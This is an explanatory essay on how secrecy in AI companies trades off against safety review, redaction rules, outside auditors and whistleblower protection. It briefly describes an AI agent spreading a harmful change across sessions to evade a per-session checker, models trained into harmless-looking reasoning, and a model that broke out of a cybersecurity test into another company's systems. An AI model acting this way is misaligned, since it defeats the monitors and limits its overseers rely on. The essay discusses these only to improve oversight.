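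Stricter compartments might have limited what the two men learned from other groups, but they could not have kept Fuchs from passing on his own work. Secrecy delayed the project and created danger at Oak Ridge, and the project still lost its most valuable secret. The project also generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

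Inconvenient rules can also lead people to weaken security. After the war, the Los Alamos official who decided which documents to declassify got tired of walking to the guarded library, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman, who needed material for a report, guessed the combination, which was the same for all nine and came from the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*. An AI researcher who has to wait two days for approval to open a file has a similar reason to keep a private copy.

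### What patent secrecy did to later inventions

Nobody can compare the Manhattan Project with an identical project run more openly, but American patents allow a better comparison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies about 11,200 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the war. Each order delayed a patent and banned the inventor from disclosing the invention, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The orders covered about one in 25 patent applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

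Gross compared patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. An application filed in 1940 might stay under a secrecy order for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only months. Simply comparing secret patents with others would have been misleading because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. For each year, Gross measured the gap between secret patents and others of the same type, then looked at how the gap changed.

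Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, after this adjustment. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions three or four years later. Secrecy apparently kept other inventors from building on the work for a few years, but the knowledge wasn't permanently lost.

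He found no clear effect among government contractors, or when he combined the two groups. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted partners, which may be why they lost less, although they also had a customer for their secret work. When a large share of a company's inventions in a field were made secret, the company was more likely to stop patenting in that field. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies. These companies may have stopped inventing in the field, or only stopped applying for patents.

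The inventions seem to have stayed secret. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and millions of digitized books. Before 1945, the words were no more common than other new words, but they spread suddenly when the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print. We can't infer much about spying from it, because a spy like Fuchs doesn't publish what he steals, and Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of the study.

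### The disagreement among RAND's experts

The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about AI companies disagreed most about measures that would slow research and discourage collaboration. Those who stressed the need for strong security and those who stressed its burdens generally accepted each other's point, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the burdens.

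Two experts who agree about the risk of theft could still disagree about whether strict security is worthwhile, because they expect it to slow research by different amounts. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Strict security cuts the chance of such a theft from 20 to 5 percent a year, which saves an average of 0.9 months of the lead (15 percent of six months). If the security slows research by 5 percent, the company loses 0.6 months of progress a year, which is less than the security saves. If it slows research by 10 percent, the company loses 1.2 months and would have been better off risking the theft.

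Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice constraints starting at ISL3, the third of RAND's five levels of protection. They also expect protecting methods to conflict with productivity more than protecting model weights does, because methods come up in so much of a company's daily work. RAND didn't measure how much secrecy slows that work.

Some of the slowdown would come from teams repeating each other's mistakes. In the earlier example of ten ideas for stabilizing training, a rival saved $5 million and five weeks by stealing a list of five that had failed. If a company hides that list from one of its own teams, and the team starts on the same problem, the company wastes the same money and time.

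### Why safety staff need to see across compartments

A safety case usually needs facts from several teams. Suppose a company wants to argue that an AI agent can safely work on its code because a second system, the checker, reviews what the agent does. Three teams each know something relevant:

| Team | What it knows | Why it isn't worried |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tools | The agent can leave itself notes between work sessions | It thinks the checker would catch any harmful plan |
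| Monitoring | The checker reviews each session separately | It thinks the agent forgets everything between sessions |
| Training data | The model's training text included a description of the checker | It thinks the checker works even if the agent knows about it |

Someone who knows all three facts can see that the agent could spread a harmful change over several sessions, each of which would look innocent to the checker. A spy pieces together a company's plans from scattered details in the same way. Compartments are meant to keep spies from combining details, but they also keep the safety team from combining the facts that reveal a risk like this one.

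The problem is worst at ISL5, RAND's highest level, where people in the most sensitive compartments can't normally work in others. Every transfer between compartments needs a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from different fields. They suggest that a company might, for example, separate information about its models' existing abilities from its future research, and generally useful methods from those specific to dangerous abilities. Someone writing a safety case for the next model would need information from both sides of each boundary.

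Executives who approve releases can also make worse decisions when secrecy hides relevant facts from them. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives the example of the British navy, which in 1912 and 1913 chose a system for aiming its ships' guns. Secrecy about the candidates and the selection was a major reason the navy picked an inferior system, which hurt it badly at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

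### What limits on AI assistants would cost

A researcher at a leading AI company who used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. That figure would measure how much the researcher relies on AI but not how much the work gains from it. Running its own models also presumably costs the company less than it charges customers.

RAND's ISL4 ban on coding assistants from outside suppliers might have little effect on OpenAI, because it can run its own models on computers it controls. A smaller company that rents its assistant from a competitor would have to switch to a model it could run itself, which might be less capable.

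OpenAI would lose more if each AI assistant could read only one compartment. Suppose a researcher gives an assistant ten tasks a week that would each take a person three hours, and restricted access cuts the share it completes from 50 to 25 percent. The assistant then completes 2.5 fewer tasks a week on average, and the researcher needs another 7.5 hours to do them.

The loss would depend on the task. An agent can probably monitor a training run with information from one team, but it might need files from three teams to find out why a new training method makes a model slower to run. Assistants with restricted access would also be less able to warn a researcher that another team had already tried an idea or found it dangerous.

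### Ways to reduce the cost

Summaries, like the one in RAND's example of the training recipe, are the easiest way to answer ordinary questions. But someone has to know what to ask, and the workers at Oak Ridge had no reason to ask whether water made uranium more dangerous. A summary may also leave out the explanation that people need to handle a new situation. A company can reduce both problems by requiring its author to list any known hazards and answer follow-up questions.

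Time limits would keep old restrictions from piling up. Wartime secrecy orders had no end date, and one contemporary said officials naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave them in place. Since 1951, American law has limited each order to one year unless the requesting agency asks to renew it, and has let inventors appeal. An AI company could similarly open a restricted method to all its researchers after six months unless its owner explained why it still needed protection. Gross's results suggest that shorter secrecy does less harm to later work. But owners may renew restrictions out of habit, and six months is too long to wait for a warning about a dangerous model.

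A company also needs a rule that information about hazards be shared across compartments immediately. Anyone who learns that another team's work could cause serious harm would have to warn that team and explain enough for it to recognize the danger elsewhere. For example, workers told only to keep boxes of nuclear material apart may not think to check the room next door unless they know that neutrons can pass through walls. A security officer could have a few hours to object, but an officer who objected would have to find another way to remove the danger.

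A spy could pretend to need information for safety reasons. The rule limits this risk by requiring the person who already knows about the hazard to give the warning, so nobody gains a new right to request files. A spy on the receiving team would still learn part of a method from some warnings. The company should write the rule before an emergency, because RAND says ISL5's strict constraints allow no exceptions even when critical systems fail.

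This rule can't help when the danger appears only after someone combines facts from different teams, as with the agent and its checker. In those cases, the company needs a few safety staff with access to every relevant compartment. Partial access helps surprisingly little, because a reviewer who can enter three of six compartments can compare only 3 of the 15 possible pairs. Reviewers also need permission to look around without a specific question, since Segrè noticed the uranium at Oak Ridge by chance when he went there about a faulty measurement. They also need the authority to withhold approval, which made the colonel listen to Feynman.

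Such reviewers would be ideal targets for a spy. At the earlier example's yearly risk of 0.1 percent per account, five reviewers with full access give the company about a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing everything at once, and more if a spy singles them out. The company can have them read the most sensitive files in pairs in a secure room, without taking copies. It can also give them an AI assistant that searches every compartment and that only they can use. None of this would stop a reviewer like Fuchs from remembering what he read. A company that follows ISL5 strictly avoids that risk, but then nobody who writes its safety cases can check whether the facts from different teams fit together.

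## How can outsiders check safety claims when documents are withheld?

People outside an AI company usually see a short public version of a safety document, which omits many of the details they would need to test its argument. Three US states have passed laws that limit what a company may remove, and a few companies let an external reviewer read the full text.

### What companies must publish, and what they may remove

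California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

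The company may redact, or remove, parts of a document before others see it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, each redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the full text for five years.

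New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these redaction rules almost word for word. New York can fine a large company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger fine is less than a twentieth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the fullest documents to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks.

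| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Legal duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed |
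| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the company explain removals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No express duty |
| How long it keeps the full text | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; audit reports for as long as the model is in use plus 5 years | At least 10 years after the model goes on sale |
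| Who sees more than the public | State emergency office gets summaries of risks from internal use | State financial regulator gets the same | State agency gets the same; an auditor reads full documents | AI Office gets the framework and a report on each model |

The state redaction rules have a large gap, because the laws require only summaries of risk assessments. Suppose a company finds that its filter misses 1.5 percent of harmful requests and that most of those requests share one feature. Its summary could give the percentage and omit the feature. The company would not have to mark a redaction, because the feature was never in the summary. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could not omit a fact that would reverse the summary's meaning. But the laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at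 the time. Someone would also first have to find out what the company left out.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets well, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to recheck a long calculation.

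The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. State officials may also see less than the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly gave them access to the audit report on request, but subject to the same redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to hold one sometimes.

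### How METR reviewed a report that the public could not fully read

Anthropic tried a voluntary form of confidential review before any of these laws took effect. In the summer of 2025, it drafted a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or otherwise act against people's interests in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic asked METR to assess the report's argument and its redactions.

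METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail. The review began on August 20, when a small METR team received a draft with the proposed redactions, and ended with publication on October 28.

| Material | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Full draft and redacted version | Redacted version, with each removal marked |
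| Anthropic's internal review of the report | Full draft and redacted version | Redacted version |
| Checklist of assumptions about the model | Questions and Anthropic's answers | Questions only |
| How much more effective computing went into the newer model | Anthropic's estimate and some of its method | A statement that METR had received an estimate |
| Staff knowledge | Answers in writing and on calls, and one private interview | METR's short account of these |

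Anthropic asked METR to judge what kind of material the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that this material could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought publishing it would add little to transparency or safety.

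One group of redactions did matter, because METR's view of what the newer models could do depended partly on how they differed from earlier ones, and Anthropic had removed those details. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but recommended summarizing them in the public version. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing, along with some details about the difference between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the two models under review. Readers still couldn't see the estimate, but they knew that part of the case depended on it.

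The strongest evidence that confidential access was useful is that it uncovered a mistake. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the public version could not have asked that follow-up question, because the answers to the checklist were confidential.

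METR's access also had limits. It couldn't verify the computing estimates. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but managed to interview only one. If one employee in ten knew something that contradicted the official answers, a single interview would have a 10 percent chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10). These figures assume that METR picks people at random and that they speak freely. Anthropic had found volunteers through an open call on its own Slack, although METR could also contact other employees privately.

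Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing and that both sides understood the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to influence METR's conclusions. That understanding was informal, so METR was relying partly on Anthropic's goodwill.

### What Anthropic's policy now promises

Anthropic has since written a version of this procedure into its voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in December. The company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report will cover its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already covered. The company will mark every redaction and aim to give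 a brief reason for each.

Anthropic's policy allows redactions on looser grounds than the state laws do. It covers "other confidential business information", which need not qualify as a trade secret, and says its list of grounds is not complete. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so this wording does not let it ignore the laws. But readers of a voluntary risk report cannot assume that every redaction would meet California's test.

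As an internal check, the policy also gives at least 200 employees the final unredacted report, and they can object if the public version is misleading. Sharing the report this widely makes it harder to keep secret.

An outside review is required only if the risk report meets two conditions. First, it must cover a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or whose help with research has contributed to doubling the pace of AI progress. Second, the redactions must be so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. A heavily redacted report therefore needs no outside review if its models fall below the capability threshold, and Anthropic itself decides whether they do.

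In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request an external review of any risk report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's first review took 69 days. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. The policy rules out removing something just because it might leak. The reviewer can't publish secrets such as a model's design, cost or size, but may criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

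Anthropic also promises to publish a redacted version of its safety roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards and related work. It calls these public goals rather than firm commitments, but anyone can still compare the original wording with the result. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its reward program for outside testers combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6 with an automated testing system. Outsiders can confirm that the goal didn't get easier along the way, but Anthropic itself compared the system's performance with that of the outside testers.

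Unlike most roadmaps, Anthropic's safety roadmap reveals little of use to competitors, who would gain almost nothing from knowing when the company will improve its filter tests. Safety goals may therefore be the easiest plans for a company to publish.

### Reviewers with more access

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

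METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and a large amount of other confidential data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

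METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same private evidence and disagreed about a threshold. This matters when a policy uses the company's own judgment of a model's abilities to decide when a review is compulsory. The public learned of the disagreement nearly four months after July 15, a long time in AI development.

The terms of this review were clearer than in 2025. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from METR's text, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. Earlier in the year, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

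METR accepted weaker terms when it worked with several companies at once. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. Companies could also remove or anonymize anything nonpublic about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

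If a company withdraws silently, readers can be misled even when every published sentence is true. For example, if five companies join such a project and one leaves after the reviewers find a serious problem, the public sees four fairly reassuring results and doesn't know there was a fifth company. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this with almost no risk to security, though it might discourage some companies from joining.

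Giving outside reviewers closer access also creates new targets for spies. Reviewers with the same access as employees learn the same secrets, but their own organizations may have weaker security. If the same reviewers work for several companies, a spy who recruits one of them could learn about all of those companies. Reviewers therefore need the same protections as the company's own safety staff.

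### What outsiders can do with partial figures

People without special access can still learn something if a company publishes relevant data. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss for 13 models, and METR used it to calculate that the loss had begun falling about seven times as fast as before. Because the record was public, others could challenge METR's interpretation within days, which they could not have done with a confidential review.

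Outsiders could only check METR's arithmetic and reasoning. They couldn't repeat OpenAI's measurements, which used its private code, or separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

OpenAI could narrow that gap without revealing how much computing it used. It could set the first model's computing at 1 and report the others as multiples of it, such as 3 or 10. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the drop in loss was due to extra computing. The multiples would still help a competitor, because anyone who discovered the true figure for one model could work out the rest. A company might accept that risk for models two years old but not for its latest.

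Epoch AI had less information when it studied Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering flaws in practice.

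Separating those two abilities was useful because people had been arguing about whether the model was dangerous in general. To settle the second question, outsiders would want to know how many false alarms the model raised, how much each search cost and whether older tools would have found the same flaws. Anthropic could publish these figures without describing any unrepaired flaw.

Partial figures are most useful for checking claims about quantities and trends, but they are a poor check on a claim that nothing has gone wrong, because a company can omit an incident without leaving a visible gap in the data.

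### When the government demands documents

A company under subpoena no longer chooses what to show. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

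The FTC can compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote privately. A voluntary reviewer can do this only if the company hands over the right messages. But the agency asks whether business practices are unfair or deceptive, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. A company that said little about a danger may not have deceived anyone. The public may also never see the documents, since federal law generally exempts material the FTC obtains in these investigations from public-records requests.

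Each demand for documents also creates copies. A company may gather the files for its own lawyers, who may load them into an outside firm's system for searching. The agency gets another set, which it may share with expert advisers or other investigators. A safety-case draft that the company kept on one restricted server could soon exist in five places, and the company controls the security of only one or two. Files held by the government can be stolen too. In 2015, the US government's personnel office revealed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

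The company and the agency can reduce this risk without hiding evidence. Investigators could read the most sensitive files on a computer at the company's office and copy only the pages they need. If a filter has an unrepaired weakness, the company could describe it first and hand over the exact wording of the requests that get past it after the repair. Both sides could agree on a date for returning or destroying the copies. These arrangements slow an investigation, and an agency that suspects deception has good reason to refuse any that leave the evidence with the company.

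Subpoenas can also change what employees write. A researcher who expects a government lawyer to read her comments on a safety case may raise her doubts in conversation instead of writing them down. The document would then be less damaging to the company if handed over, but the company would have a less complete record of its own problems.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the greatest danger comes from systems the public doesn't know about. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that if a company developed very advanced AI in secret, a small group of insiders would decide whether to trust it, and most of the experts who could find a mistake in their reasoning wouldn't know there was anything to check. He also worries that secrecy would let a few people gain too much power.

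Current law requires little public disclosure about models that companies use only internally. In California, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to someone else. If only its own staff use the model, the company need only send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have similar rules. Anthropic's policy goes further. It requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed in public. However, Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that threshold.

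Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing details about an AI system would help others build it, possibly with fewer precautions. Many outside experts also couldn't say much about a system they had never used. A company could get most of the benefit of outside review by showing everything to a few trusted reviewers, who are easier to vet and watch than the whole research community.

The answer depends on how likely each reader is to find an error. In the invented figures below, an expert with the full document has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular error, and an expert with only the public version has a 0.5 percent chance.

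| Readers | Chance that at least one notices the mistake |
|---|---|
| 10 insiders with the full document | 18% |
| The same 10 insiders and 15 external reviewers, all with the full document | 40% |
| 200 outside experts with the public version | 63% |

In this example, the large group does best even though each member sees much less. The real advantage of outsiders could be greater, because people at one company often share the same assumptions and so miss the same mistakes. But if the company removed the line containing the mistake, the 200 outsiders have no chance of finding it.

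Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of a safety case that outsiders can judge without secrets, such as its main claim, its assumptions and the amount of testing. The security reply is strongest for test questions, training methods and unfixed weaknesses, which a few reviewers with full access can check but the public can't. Neither argument justifies hiding the existence of a dangerous system, because reviewers can't ask to see the safety case for a model they don't know about.

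### How the US government decided what to reveal about the atomic bomb

The US government faced a similar choice in 1945. On August 12, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of the bomb and how the project had produced its explosive material, but not how to build the weapon. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens could make wise decisions about the bomb only if they were informed. General Groves, who had imposed strict secrecy during the war, supported publication partly because scientists would then know that they could discuss what was in the report and nothing more.

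Smyth and another physicist, Richard Tolman, set written rules for what to include. A fact first had to be important for understanding the project or truly useful to American scientists. It also had to pass at least one of these tests:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from public knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
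- A team of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

An AI company could borrow most of these rules. It would first ask whether readers need a fact, then compare what an adversary would gain from it with what the adversary could easily learn anyway. In the marked-up safety case for the invented model Marten, the company would release the number of testers and attempts, because this information helps readers far more than attackers.

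The one-year test would be a mistake for AI. Building an atomic bomb took years and enormous factories, so a discovery that saved only the work of a college laboratory made little difference. A small team could probably find a weakness in an AI filter in much less than a year, so the test would let the company publish it while anyone with an account could still exploit it. The test would also release many training methods, even though, at the eight-month rate, a one-year lead in methods is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much computing power. A company should instead ask whether an adversary could find the information before the company fixes the problem or the information loses its value.

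The Smyth Report also shows how redaction can distort a true account. It said far more about physics than about chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, because much of the physics was already public and much of the rest was secret. This helped create a lasting impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. A safety report could mislead in the same way if the company publishes its test scores, which are easy to release, and removes most of what it knows about weaknesses in its safeguards. Readers might then think the testing was the main reason to feel safe.

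The first printing of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, mentioned that a by-product of the nuclear reaction had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, Washington, from working. The edition that Princeton University Press sold to the public left this out, but Soviet translators also had the first printing and restored it. Anyone who compares two versions of a document can see what its owner now considers sensitive. AI companies update their safety documents often, so they need to decide on redactions before they publish the first version.

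### Do companies call too much a trade secret?

Companies have a reason to overuse the label, since it can hide embarrassing passages. They make the first decision about what to withhold, and a reader who can't see a passage can't prove that it was merely embarrassing. The law in California and New York doesn't require an independent check of those decisions.

Chemical companies surely had good reason to keep some information secret, but they seem to have claimed confidentiality for more than they were prepared to defend. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 percent of notices about new chemicals contained information that the companies claimed was confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency challenged few of these claims, and companies withdrew nearly all of those it did challenge.

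The direct evidence about AI companies is thinner and more favorable to them. METR read what Anthropic had removed in 2025 and found the redactions justified. But Anthropic had invited the review and knew that METR would comment on its choices, so it had a strong reason to remove little. The result is almost no evidence about companies that nobody has checked. The multi-company project is less reassuring, because METR reported that participants removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. METR didn't consider these details important enough to flag individually, and the companies may have had good reasons for removing them.

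The available evidence therefore shows that AI companies could abuse the label with little risk of getting caught, but not that they routinely do. A reviewer can test each claim by asking what a rival would gain from the removed passage. Anthropic could easily answer that question about a passage on how it filters its training data, but a company would find it much harder to answer about a passage saying that staff had too little time to test a model.

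A reviewer can discourage abuse by checking only a sample of a company's redactions. The company could number every redaction, and the reviewer could choose 20 at random and publish how many passed the test. Under the five-year rule, a state attorney general who investigates an accident in 2030 can also ask for the full text of a report from 2027 and see whether the company removed a trade secret or a warning. By then, many of the report's technical secrets will be worthless to a rival.

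## Does protection against spies silence whistleblowers?

An external reviewer of a company's redactions can only check documents that the company admits to having. If managers left a danger out of every report, outsiders will probably hear about it only from an employee. But an employee who takes a worrying test result to a regulator or a journalist may behave much like a spy, by opening unfamiliar files, copying some of them and contacting someone outside. Security staff who watch for spies are therefore likely to notice whistleblowers too.

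### How tools for catching spies expose whistleblowers

RAND's framework for protecting AI research methods introduces whistleblower reporting at ISL2, the second of its five levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a way for staff to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. That clearly covers a researcher who thinks a colleague is stealing a training recipe, but it may not cover one who thinks a model is too dangerous to use.

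Behavior monitoring and document watermarks start at ISL3, and the most intrusive measures come at ISL4:

- The company marks each person's copy of a sensitive document, so a page that appears in a newspaper can lead back to the person who supplied it.
- It reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. An employee who wants to criticize its safety testing in public may have to show it the criticism first.
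- Staff with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to pressure. A friendship with a reporter might count.
- A surveillance program combines building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings, and the content of messages with records of who sent them to whom.

RAND's description of the surveillance program includes no exception for messages to a lawyer or regulator. ISL3 and ISL4 keep the reporting channel from ISL2 but don't strengthen it as surveillance increases. Compartments also make whistleblowers easier to find, because a leak from a compartment of 20 people has only 20 suspects.

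In a hypothetical company of 5,000 people, two are spies and 20 are preparing to report a danger. Monitoring software flags 80 percent of both spies and whistleblowers because they behave alike, and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags about 67 people, of whom 16 are whistleblowers and one or two are spies. An investigator who questions all 67 will frighten far more whistleblowers than spies.

OpenAI reportedly uses a tool that is better suited to finding whistleblowers than spies, because it starts from a published article and a foreign intelligence service doesn't publish what it steals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, citing The Information, the security team gives a news article about the company to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system looks for files or channels that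 contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' shares to pressure them into promising never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who argues against secret AI development, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

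In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

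Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may keep quiet either way.

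### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent them from reporting it. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report danger only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this group could include a large share of the staff or only part of the safety team, and that courts may have to decide. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower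 Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen only that break-in probably would not have met this requirement. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a risk of significant harm to even one person.

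Any employee in California can report a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, to a government agency. But the state's general whistleblower law does not stop employers from acting against staff who disclose trade secrets. SB 53's own whistleblower protections for safety staff have no such exception, so a safety researcher may be better protected than a programmer who reports the same document.

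If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

Large developers must also let these safety employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person. This may be easy, since few people are eligible to use the channel.

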